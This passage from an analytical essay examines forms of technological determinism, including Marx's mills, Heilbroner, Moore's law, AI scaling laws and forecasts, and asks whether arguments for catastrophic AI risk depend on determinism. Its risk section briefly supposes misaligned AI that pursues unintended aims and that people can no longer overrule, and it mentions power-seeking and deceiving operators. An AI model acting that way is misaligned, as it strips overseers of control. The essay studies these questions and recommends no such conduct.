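# Forms of technological determinism in arguments for catastrophic AI risk

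## What does technological determinism claim, and what forms does it take?

Technological determinism is a family of claims about how technology and society affect each other. Some determinists hold that technology develops by a logic of its own, some that it shapes society more than society shapes it, and many hold both. The best-known statement is Karl Marx's 1847 line that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill one with the industrial capitalist. Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?* (edited with Leo Marx), dates the modern debate from that line. The line is doubtful as history, because Donald MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points to work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills in favor of central water mills, which gave them more scope for exacting dues. That would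 mean the lords influenced which kind of mill was used.

Historians of technology mostly reject determinism in its strong forms, and people now use "determinist" as a label for their opponents. Determinism has returned in arguments about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, finds the idea of technology as an autonomous force in the popular fear that AI will take over from humans, a fear that appeared earlier in *Frankenstein* and in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related criticism of forecasts of superintelligent AI. If this criticism is right, the objections to determinism also apply to warnings of an AI catastrophe. It is right only if people who give such warnings have to assume that technology is beyond human control.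 Whether they do depends on what "beyond human control" means, and determinists have meant several quite different things by it.

### The autonomy claim and the shaping claim

The autonomy claim is that technology develops by an internal logic largely independent of human choice. The shaping claim is that technology, once in use, determines or strongly shapes social arrangements. MacKenzie separates the two because calling technology the prime mover of history requires both claims. If machines drive history but social relations determine which machines people make, then machines are only an intermediate cause.

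A person can hold either claim without the other. In 1962, for example, the historian Lynn White made a very large shaping claim about the medieval stirrup without making an autonomy claim. He argued that the stirrup braced a rider firmly enough to charge with a lance under the arm, that the Franks of the eighth century built an army around such riders, and that feudalism grew out of the land their rulers granted in return for service. But he also wrote that a new device only opens a door and compels nobody to walk through it. The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups too and kept fighting on foot. White was not wholly consistent about this, and elsewhere wrote of things happening inevitably.

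The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone could think that the stirrup was inevitable, because any people that rides to war will keep improving its saddles and find much the same improvements, and still deny that it transformed society. Most historians now reject White's thesis, and one rival explanation is compatible with this view. Stephen Morillo attributes the rise of cavalry to weak central governments, which could not recruit and drill good infantry, so nobles who already owned horses did the fighting. Morillo does not say that the stirrup was inevitable, but if this explanation is right, feudalism had political causes whether or not it was.

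Different evidence counts against each claim. The usual evidence against autonomy is the history of the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied. Sporting riders wanted speed and bought machines with a huge front wheel, which were fast but unstable. Other people wanted transport, and the safety bicycle, with its equal wheels, gave them a safer but duller ride. Andrew Feenberg stresses in *Democratic Rationalization* that the two designs coexisted for years and that neither was a stage in the development of the other. The high-wheeler started to look like a clumsy first attempt only after the safety bicycle had won and had received all the later improvements.

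Feenberg divides the idea of a fixed path into two parts. The first is that designs progress from lower to higher levels, and the second is that they do so through a single sequence of necessary stages. The history of the bicycle is evidence against the second part but not the first. It is also compatible with a looser version of the autonomy claim, in which technology can develop by many routes but most lead to the same result. Some practical two-wheeler might have appeared in any industrial society, whichever group of riders had prevailed in the 1880s.

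Feenberg argues against the shaping claim using the British debate over the Factory Bill of 1844. Factory owners regarded child labour as a requirement of machinery they had installed with children in mind. Sir James Graham, speaking for them, warned that a shorter working day for women and children would clash with the depreciation cycle of the machines, lower wages and make it impossible to survive foreign competition. The regulators won anyway. Factory labour became more intensive, and children became learners instead of workers. They later entered the labour market with more skill and discipline, which machine designers soon took for granted. Feenberg concludes that the technical system is tremendously flexible. The case shows that the machinery left much more room for change than its owners admitted. It is weaker evidence that technology leaves a society free, because the factory system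 itself survived the reform.

### From hard to soft

The autonomy and shaping claims can be held at different strengths. Smith and Leo Marx, in the introduction to their volume, rank determinist views from hard to soft. Tara Conley explains their distinction in a set of course notes, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. At the hard end, the power to bring about change comes from technology itself, while at the soft end, technology sits inside a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. Hard determinism holds both claims at full strength, so that human choices make little or no difference to the outcome. Soft determinism treats technology as one strong cause among several and leaves room for choice.

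Nearly everyone counts as a "soft" determinist, because hardly anybody thinks that technology has no effects. Robert Keel, in *Technological Determinism*, offers two sharper versions. In the first, technological change is a catalyst, necessary for a social change but not sufficient. In the second, it fixes the range of options, and a society's beliefs and values settle which one the society takes. This second version matches one of two senses of "determine" that MacKenzie takes from the critic Raymond Williams. The word can mean to impose a result, as a court does when it determines a matter, or to set bounds, as the determination of a lease does. A technology that determines in the second sense limits what people can do, but they can still act within those limits and push against them.

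Thomas Edison's electric lamp is a worked case of determination as limit-setting. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti used it to argue that the physical world shapes technology along with society, and NYU's *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the reasoning. Between 1877 and 1882 Edison set out to copy gas lighting, with a central supply and a separate control for each light. Separate switches called for a parallel circuit, in which every lamp has the same voltage across it and the currents of all the lamps add up in the supply line. A lamp of resistance R that uses power P draws a current I, where P = I²R, so I = √(P/R). With n such lamps the line carries n times that current. If the line has resistance r, it wastes power equal to

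r × (nI)² = n²Pr/R.

Edison could reduce the energy wasted in the wires by lowering their resistance (r), which took more copper than the business could afford, or by raising the resistance of the lamps (R). Once he had decided to imitate gas lighting, physics and cost left him no option but the high-resistance lamp. Low-resistance arc lights wired in series also worked, but they all had to be switched on and off together. Vincenti concludes that such constraints are "not impelling causes". For hard determinism to hold, the decision to imitate gas would also have to be forced, and Ohm's law does not force it.

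Social shaping is further from hard determinism than soft determinism is. It holds that social groups, interests and institutions decide what technologies become and do. Social constructivists in the sociology of technology hold a strong form of this view. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* also argues a strong version, in which people bargain and fight over new technologies and the results could always have been different. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, by the communication scholars Paragas and Lin, treats technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum, and much of the serious work falls between them. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of Smith and Marx's volume, describes two such positions. Thomas Hughes argues that large technical systems gather momentum, so constructivism best explains young systems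 and determinism best explains mature ones. Thomas Misa attributes the difference to scale. He argues that determinist claims come from people who study whole societies, and that these claims tend to fail when someone examines a single firm closely, though the close view misses the large trends.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defined technological determinism as claims that place greater emphasis on the autonomous and society-shaping tendencies of technology. This definition suits this middle ground, since a person can give those tendencies more weight than constructivists do without giving them all of it. Dafoe agrees with Misa that scale matters most in deciding which side is right about a given case. He also proposes a mechanism, in which economic and military competition keeps societies on a narrow set of paths, whatever their members would prefer.

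One drawback of Dafoe's definition is that it describes a direction of emphasis, which no single case could refute. Showing that an argument is determinist in this sense is therefore not yet an objection to it. A critic must also show that the emphasis is too strong for the case in question.

### Bimber's three kinds

Bruce Bimber, also a political scientist, classified determinist views in a 1990 article and again in a chapter of the 1994 volume. He sorted them by where technology's apparent force comes from.

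According to the nomological account, laws of nature fix the course of history by working through artefacts, so that each state of technology leads to the next and brings a matching form of society with it, whatever anyone wants. The 1990 article calls this the "logical sequence" account. The Frailest Thing gives the economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" as representative of this view.

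The normative account attributes technology's power over society to people's values. A society that makes efficiency its overriding norm stops judging its machines by other standards and then experiences them as autonomous. Jacques Ellul, the French author of *The Technological Society*, is close to this view.

On the unintended-consequence account, technology escapes control because its effects are neither foreseen nor wanted. Lynn White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, gives the chimney as an example. Before chimneys, everyone in a northern European great house, from lord to servant, ate and slept in one hall around one fire. Chimneys allowed fireplaces on any floor, and lords and ladies withdrew to private rooms. The ranks of the household lost touch with one another, and class feeling grew. White doubts that anybody much before the 1370s could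 have assessed the worse effects properly, and by then nobody could reverse the process.

Bimber holds that only the nomological account counts as technological determinism, because only it makes technology the cause and has earlier conditions fix later ones. An account based on norms of efficiency fails the first requirement, since people hold those norms and could in principle give them up. An account based on unforeseen effects fails the second, because such effects may still have depended on choices that could have gone otherwise. Bimber then tests the nomological account as a theory of history, using Marx as the case in both publications, and finds it implausible.

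The two classifications sort views differently, because Smith and Marx grade how much room is left for choice and Bimber asks what removes that room. Ellul is a very hard determinist on Smith and Marx's scale but not a technological determinist at all by Bimber's classification. The nomological account in its strict form can only be hard. Unintended-consequence views fit the hard–soft scale badly. The people who put in chimneys chose to do so, and the common hall would have lasted longer if they had chosen otherwise, but they had no means of aiming at the result. "Beyond human control" can thus mean that choices have no effect, or that they have large effects that nobody can steer. Both are alarming, but better foresight helps only with the second.

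| Form | What would have to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | What people build, and what it does to them, stays nearly the same across all the choices open to them | A society that refuses or redirects a major technology, with lasting results |
| Soft determinism | Technology narrows the options or supplies a necessary cause, and choice settles the rest | Outcomes that ignore choice entirely, or that vary freely whatever the technology |
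| Nomological determinism | Laws lead from each state of technology to the next and to a matching society, with no help from norms | The same technology leading to different successors or different societies |
| Normative determinism | A society ranks efficiency so high that other aims stop counting | The society regularly gives up efficiency for other aims |
| Unintended-consequence determinism | Major effects arrive unforeseen and unwanted, and escape control | People generally foresee such effects, or correct them in time |
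| Social shaping | Interests and institutions explain both the design and its effects | Societies with very different interests converge on one design and the same effects |

Real cases rarely fit just one form of determinism. White describes two medieval weapons whose histories support opposite conclusions. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow on moral grounds, except against infidels. The ban failed because armies at war would not give up a weapon that outranged and outhit the alternatives. This seems to support determinism, or at least Dafoe's mechanism of competition. Cannon appeared at Florence in 1326. They were expensive, slow and inaccurate, while a good trebuchet, a stone-thrower with a counterweight, could hit the same spot on a wall repeatedly. Yet by the end of the century armies had practically discarded the trebuchet. White explains that cannon made a splendid noise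 and conferred status, and that gunners and founders needed decades more to make them as effective as trebuchets. If White is right about the motive, armies chose status over efficiency during an arms race, which is hard to reconcile with strict normative determinism or the view that competition always picks the better weapon.

### The premises of an argument for catastrophic AI risk

In debates about AI, a catastrophic risk is usually a risk of harm to civilisation as a whole, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of people's power to run their own affairs. People could cause such harm by deliberately misusing AI, but many of the arguments concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The fear is about misaligned systems that are more capable than people, or that people depend on so heavily that they can no longer overrule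 them. A misaligned system of modest ability is only a nuisance.

An argument that AI will lead to catastrophe needs three premises. The development premise is that people will build dangerously capable AI. The effect premise is that this AI will fail or act in a seriously harmful way. The response premise is that people and institutions will not correct the harm in time.

The autonomy claim, if true, would directly support the development premise. The effect premise looks like an instance of the shaping claim, though much of it is plain engineering. A person doesn't need a theory of history to determine whether a training method gives a system the aims its makers intended. The response premise draws on ideas like Hughes's momentum. Van de Poel cites a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know enough about its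 effects to steer it. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is very hard. Warnings are meant to get around this dilemma. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses which warnings lead to concerted action and which ones governments ignore.

A little probability makes the role of choice exact. Let h stand for a set of human choices: laws, treaties, research budgets, decisions about what to release and when. Then the risk, given h, is

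P(built | h) × P(harmful failure | built, h) × P(not corrected | failure, built, h).

This is the chain rule for three events that must all occur, and it holds whether or not determinism is true. Hard determinists claim that the factors barely change as h varies, while soft determinists claim that they change within limits.

Suppose that the factors on the present course are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to a risk of 0.18, and that more cautious choices would lower them to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, reducing the risk to 0.042. A soft determinist can accept both calculations and add that no choice open to anybody would get the first factor below 0.7. A hard determinist would say that the lower values are impossible, because the factors stay near their first values whatever people do. Both agree that the present risk is 18 per cent. The sign of determinism is therefore a claim that different choices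 would hardly change the risk, rather than a high estimate of it.

Because the factors multiply, changing one of them can change the risk. Suppose that dangerously capable AI is certain to come, so that the first factor is 1 for every h. If some set of choices could reduce the third factor to 0.01, the risk under those choices would be at most 1 per cent. Determinism about development therefore does not imply fatalism about catastrophe, which would require all three factors to be fixed at values well above zero. Anyone who warns of catastrophe and then recommends a treaty or a research programme is assuming that at least one factor can change.

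The unintended-consequence account fits here indirectly, because it concerns what people know about how the factors depend on h, not how strong that dependence is. The factors might depend strongly on h, but if nobody knows which choices lower them, a well-meant policy could raise the risk.

How much P(built | h) varies also depends on whose choices h contains. It may hardly change if h covers a single company's decisions, since a competitor would build the system a few months later, but it may change a great deal if h covers the decisions of every leading company and government together. An engineer who says that the technology is coming regardless may therefore be right about their own firm's choices, but that isn't evidence that the technology is coming regardless of what everyone does.

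## Does technology follow laws of its own, and does AI?

The strongest ground for saying that a technology will come whatever people do would be a law of history that makes it come. Nomological determinists believe in such laws. To pass Bimber's test, the laws must allow each state of the world only one successor, whatever anyone wants, and they must work through physical artefacts, such as mills, engines and chips. A theory in which climate fixes the course of history would be determinist but not technological. The restriction to artefacts matters because people often use "technology" to include skills, knowledge and ways of organising work, which makes it hard to tell whether a claim that technology drives history means anything more than that people do.

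### Marx's mills

The standard test case is Marx's remark about the hand mill and the steam mill. Taken literally, it fails quickly. The nomological account doesn't allow the same technology to exist in many different societies, but Michalis Assimakopoulos's *Technological Determinism: A Technological or a Social Theory?* reports Max Weber's comment that hand mills worked in many social settings. The remark is an aphorism, though, and people who take Marx for a determinist rely more on his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He wrote there that people enter into "relations of production" appropriate to the stage their "productive forces" have reached, and that an era of social revolution begins when those relations start to hold the forces back.

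Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, defends the determinist reading of Marx, which most Marxists find vulgar. On Shaw's account, the productive forces are tools, raw materials and labour power, meaning people's capacity to work. The relations of production are how people work together and who owns what. As the forces grow, the existing relations eventually prevent people from making full use of them, and economic troubles follow. People are rational and don't want to lose what they have gained, so they reorganise work and, if they have to, ownership. The rest of society changes with these relations. According to Marx, feudalism ended in this way because early entrepreneurs had productive forces that they could not use effectively under feudal arrangements.

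MacKenzie replies by pointing to the order of events in Marx's long history of the machine in *Capital*. In that history, capitalism began without new machinery. Merchants took on impoverished textile workers, who went on spinning and weaving as before, but with equipment and raw materials that now belonged to the merchant. Employers then gathered workers under one roof, where they could supervise them and prevent theft, and split the work into small tasks. The wire for a needle passed through the hands of 72 and sometimes 92 specialised workers. Production still depended on craft skill, which gave workers leverage in disputes. Machines transferred that skill to equipment the employer owned. So in the case Marx studied most closely, social relations shaped machinery, and organisational change created both the place for the machine and the need for it.

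The two readings are closer than they look. Shaw admits that "technological determinism" is "a slight misnomer", since labour power seems to be the most important of the productive forces. MacKenzie thinks this concession affects much more than the label, because labour power includes conscious human activity. Bimber similarly concludes that Marx does not count as a technological determinist, because he attributes to human drives what a technological determinist has to attribute to artefacts. Shaw's own reconstruction also relies on a human drive, the rational wish to keep productive gains. Without that wish, nothing in the reconstruction leads from a better mill to a new system of property.

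A theory can fail Bimber's test for technological determinism and still imply that history is fixed. Suppose people everywhere always adopted the more productive tool and rearranged society to suit it. History would then follow a fixed course, but Bimber would not call this technological determinism, because the cause would be human nature.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, examines how much of Marx's remark holds when it is stated carefully. He asks whether technology develops in a fixed order and, separately, how a given technology could impose a form of society.

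He argues that technologies must appear in a fixed order. The steam mill comes after the hand mill because the conquest of nature "follows one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, nobody can reach the age of hydroelectric plants without first mastering steam, or the nuclear age without first living through the age of electricity. He offers three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances look incremental in retrospect, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Many scientists would also be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

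Heilbroner says this falls well short of proof, and he looks for deeper reasons. One is that people can't apply knowledge that nobody has. Another is material competence, the ability to make what a design requires. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Many other industries also have to adapt their products to the new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital, and both build up slowly.

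These are good reasons to think that some technologies cannot come early, but they don't show that a technology must come once people can build it, which is what a nomological determinist needs to show. Even if a steam mill requires accurate cylinders, a society could bore excellent cylinders and use them only for cannon. Heilbroner more or less concedes this, since he limits the fixed sequence to societies that are interested in developing productive technology. One of his footnotes also fits poorly with his idea of a single avenue. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying as evidence that inventions arrive in clusters. Inventions may well cluster because inventors draw on the same knowledge, but 21 ways to fly suggest that technology can advance by more than one route.

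Heilbroner claims less about technology's effect on society. He argues that a technology requires a particular kind of labour force and supervision. Hand-mill technology, by which he means late medieval technology in general, required craftsmen who could work at home and at irregular hours. Steam required operatives who came to the factory and kept to the machinery's schedule, and the master of a workshop gave way to the manager of a plant. But he does not think these requirements directly determine the form of society. The Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist, and he suggests that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "the industrial manager" instead of "the industrial capitalist". Japan had women office workers and great modern newspapers with practically no help from typewriters and typesetting machines,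 which some engineers had credited with producing them. Heilbroner therefore recommends what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism". He wrote that the computer would surely bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but that nobody could say whether it would bring the latter-day capitalist or the commissar.

He then sets three limits on the thesis. Societies differ greatly in how much they invent, for reasons that historians barely understand. Rewards and incentives steer invention towards war, farming or industry. And a new technique has to suit existing institutions, so labour-saving machines spread little where labour is cheap. Interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive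 labour and no guild traditions.

The essay ends with a historical explanation of determinism. Heilbroner thinks technology feels like an outside force in a period of "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets and science drive technical change and public means of controlling it are still rudimentary. Assimakopoulos reads Heilbroner's much later rejoinder similarly, as an account of how machines make history in a specific context, not of how they run by themselves. The first part of the 1967 essay fits the nomological account, but the conclusion does not, because it makes technology's apparent autonomy depend on a political condition that people could change.

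### Moore's law

Heilbroner complained that he knew of no empirical studies of whether technology follows a fixed sequence, but a candidate already existed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a microchip was doubling every year, and he expected the doubling to continue. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. The trend then held well enough for long enough that the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi described it in 2005 as "raw technological determinism".

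This view rests on the observation, made in a piece published by the IT History Society, that the cultural upheaval and great changes in world politics since 1960 don't show in the curve of chip density. If social groups decide what technologies become, it's odd that so much social change left no mark. The claim may have been partly meant to provoke, though. The writer, who had earlier suggested in an article that the emperor of social construction has no clothes, adds, "I don't believe that, but I was being provocative."

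The usual objection is that the trend held because firms planned for it and paid for it. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling the chips of Fairchild and later Intel, and beating competitors. Intel depended on other companies to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps, which are shared plans for what chip technology should achieve and when. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares Moore's law to legislation. Each firm knows what to aim for even if it doesn't know exactly what the others are doing, and even the heads of chip companies feel they have little choice.

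Moore's law also changed over time. Mollick (2006) describes a sequence of related laws, which became a fixed fact in the industry through foreign competition. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32. Physicists also revise their estimates of constants, but not because the constants themselves have changed.

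Planning alone does not explain Moore's law either, since no roadmap would have made aircraft double their speed every two years for half a century. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* denies that anything about the law was inevitable and calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, but also suggests that it may reflect the special properties of silicon. Both the material and the effort seem necessary. Silicon allowed decades of shrinking, and companies spent what it took to achieve it. This also explains why the upheavals of the 1960s did not bend the curve, which impressed Ceruzzi. The protesters had no control over it, and the people in the chip industry who did were trying to keep it straight.

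Keeping such a curve straight tends to get more expensive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If the pace of progress is research effort multiplied by research productivity, then a constant pace requires twice the effort after 13 years and four times the effort after 26. A steady trend would then partly reflect rising budgets.

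### Scaling laws in AI

The regularities in AI that researchers call scaling laws look more like physics than Moore's law does. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources used in training it. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α.

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put α at about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is roughly a million times as much. (Many later versions of the formula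 add a constant for the error that no amount of compute can remove.)

Could this be the kind of law that Bimber's test demands? It does concern artefacts, and within the range that researchers have tested it seems to hold whatever anyone wants. But the formula has no date in it. It relates error to compute, and people decide how much compute to buy. To turn it into a forecast, somebody has to add an assumption about spending. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, the loss after t years is

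L(t) = L(0) × g^(−αt).

With g = 4 and α = 0.05, the loss falls by about 7 per cent a year. With g = 1, it doesn't fall unless researchers find better methods. Historical circumstances enter only through g, which depends on investors, chip factories, power stations and export rules. A scaling law limits what a developer can get for a given outlay, much as Ohm's law limited Edison, but neither law obliges anyone to build anything.

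Nobody can tell from an 11 per cent fall in prediction error whether a model will have abilities that matter to society, such as running a laboratory or deceiving its operators. Developers therefore track capability separately by scoring successive models on sets of tasks, and these scores can also rise fairly smoothly.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organisational investment. If that is right, the trend depends on spending, because the lab moved above it by spending more. The lab also said that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up its progress, and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

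This is a company's explanation of its own result, with no controlled comparison behind it, and the company has not been entirely consistent. The News International reported in November 2026, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu had told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The disagreement matters for the autonomy claim because the more of the research AI does, the less a capability trend depends on human researchers, and the nearer AI comes to developing by a logic of its own. Even then, AI would need chips and electricity, which people would still be supplying, at least at first, so the trend would still depend on their consent.

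### Forecasts and the shape of the curve

Some writers on AI claim something like a law of history. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that by 2025 or earlier progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known modern proponent, accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that a new one always takes over and rises more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil extends this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the beginning of the universe and predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini find a more secular version in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who sometimes explains exponential growth by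 costs and incentives and sometimes treats it as a property of technology itself.

Their main criticism is that such forecasts assume the trajectory that they need to establish. They describe three possible worlds, according to whether obstacles to innovation grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. The first stagnates, the second grows steadily, and the third has an intelligence explosion. Past data do not settle which one people live in, and a little mathematics shows why. Suppose that a quantity x grows towards a ceiling K along an S-curve:

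dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K).

A quantity following an S-curve grows at 99 per cent of the pure exponential rate when it is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and still at 90 per cent of that rate when it is at 10 per cent. With noisy measurements, the early part of an S-curve and an exponential look the same. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits S-curves to a wide range of trends, have long argued over this distinction. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves will flatten. S-curves are no safer than exponentials as a universal law. Modis once estimated that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising.

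This criticism is strong against anyone who extrapolates from the Big Bang. It has less force against forecasts for the next two or three years, which need only assume that a measured trend has not yet reached its bend. Even so, forecasters with access to much the same evidence disagree widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

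The milestones differ, and the panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress. But the first milestone looks at least as demanding as the second, so the definitions probably don't explain a gap of about twenty years. Much of the gap must come from what forecasters assume about bottlenecks and about how far AI will speed up AI research. This means that nobody has a law of AI progress from which to calculate a date. It doesn't refute determinism, since a process can follow strict laws and still be hard to predict, as the weather is. The AI Futures Project also expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that a believer in a strict law wouldn't need.

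### Whether a risk argument needs a law

To believe the development premise, a person needs a high overall probability that people will build dangerously capable AI. This is an average over the choices that people might make:

P(built) = Σ P(h) × P(built | h),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of choices h. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that governments let development run, in which case dangerous AI arrives with probability 0.95, and a 10 per cent chance of a strict treaty, which lowers that probability to 0.3. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.89. The premise is then very likely true, although the treaty would cut the probability by more than two thirds. A strict law would require 0.95 in both cases, or 1. The argument for danger doesn't need that, because it can rest on a guess about what governments will probably do. Competition between developers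 is one reason for such a guess, and a law of history is a much more ambitious one.

Some authors claim more than the argument needs. Anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable in Kurzweil's sense is relying on a law, so the objections to Heilbroner's single avenue apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI catastrophe, had made the weaker claim in 2009 that a radically transformed humanity is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, and neither condition is certain. Fisher and Severini suspect that belief in the law comes back through the expert surveys Bostrom later used to estimate dates. One of the surveys had a response rate of 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. If Fisher and Severini are right, Bostrom's probabilities were too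 high or too confident for the evidence available at the time, but they were still estimates that a better survey could correct.

The effect premise may seem to need laws too, such as a law that very capable systems tend to seek power. That generalisation would describe how certain machines behave once somebody has built and trained them. It could be true without fixing the course of history, just as the fact that boilers burst above a certain pressure does not fix it.

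*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "determinism" both for the philosophical thesis and for a way of constructing scenarios that gives priority to technical momentum. An author who rejects every law of history can still work this way, by extending the compute curve to 2030 and only then asking how people will react. The paper describes the method as useful for finding physical limits, such as energy, and for mapping likely paths. But the method understates how much institutions and interests shape the path, and so misses points where people could change it. In a scenario built from a scaling law, those points are hidden in the growth rate of compute, which the author has to assume before the formula can give a date.

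## Is it inevitable that AI able to replace people will be built?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, defend something close to hard determinism about technological development. This is a much stronger view than that dangerously capable AI will probably arrive. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will invent much the same things in much the same order whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In their view, bans and subsidies can likewise only delay the outcome they expect, which is AI agents that can take over whole jobs.

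Their argument has four premises:

1. Technologies depend on one another in an order that nobody designed, and each tends to appear soon after its prerequisites.
2. Simultaneous inventions, and the similarities between societies that had no contact, show that this order is much the same everywhere.
3. People can hold a technology back only if it has a good substitute or pays off slowly.
4. AI that replaces workers has no good substitute and pays off quickly.

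If all four are true, somebody will build AI that can do any job, and the only choice left is whether to speed this up or leave it to others. That would also largely establish the development premise, since a system able to do any job could do the work of a weapons designer or a hacker.

The authors attribute the fixed course to both physical constraints and economic incentives. Incentives influence only people who want wealth or power, so by Bimber's test their claim is partly a theory of human nature. It is also bolder than Heilbroner's claim of a fixed sequence, which applied only to societies interested in productive technology.

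### Does technology arrive in a fixed order?

Strategy games such as *Civilization* popularized the "tech tree," in which players unlock each invention by acquiring the ones it depends on. Real technologies depend on one another in roughly the same way. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a project to chart these dependencies, which so far contains more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections. The chart is a directed acyclic graph, in which every arrow runs from an earlier invention to a later one and no path leads back to its start.

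A graph of this kind constrains the order of inventions much less than a sequence does. Lens grinding has to come before the telescope, and generating electricity before electric lighting, but neither fact settles whether telescopes or electric lights come first. If there are two lines of five inventions, and each invention needs only the one before it in its own line, the ten inventions can appear in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 different orders. Drago makes this point about weapons in *Technocalvinism*, replying to the Mechanize essay that nobody needs bigger arrows in order to build bigger shields. Similarly, software for attacking computers does not, in principle, have to come before software for defending them.

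The claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites has some exceptions. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and Egyptians had used water clocks long before that. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass, according to Asterisk, is an Italian painting from 1338. Barnett and colleagues could answer that water clocks already did the job, so nobody urgently needed an hourglass. That may be right, but it would mean that inventions depend on demand as well as on technical prerequisites.

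Their example from AI has the same gap. Using the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But Nvidia's revenue reflects what people chose to spend on chips. Drago lists other choices that sped up AI: Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but it's hard to believe these choices made no difference to the date.

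Simultaneous invention is better evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such cases were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

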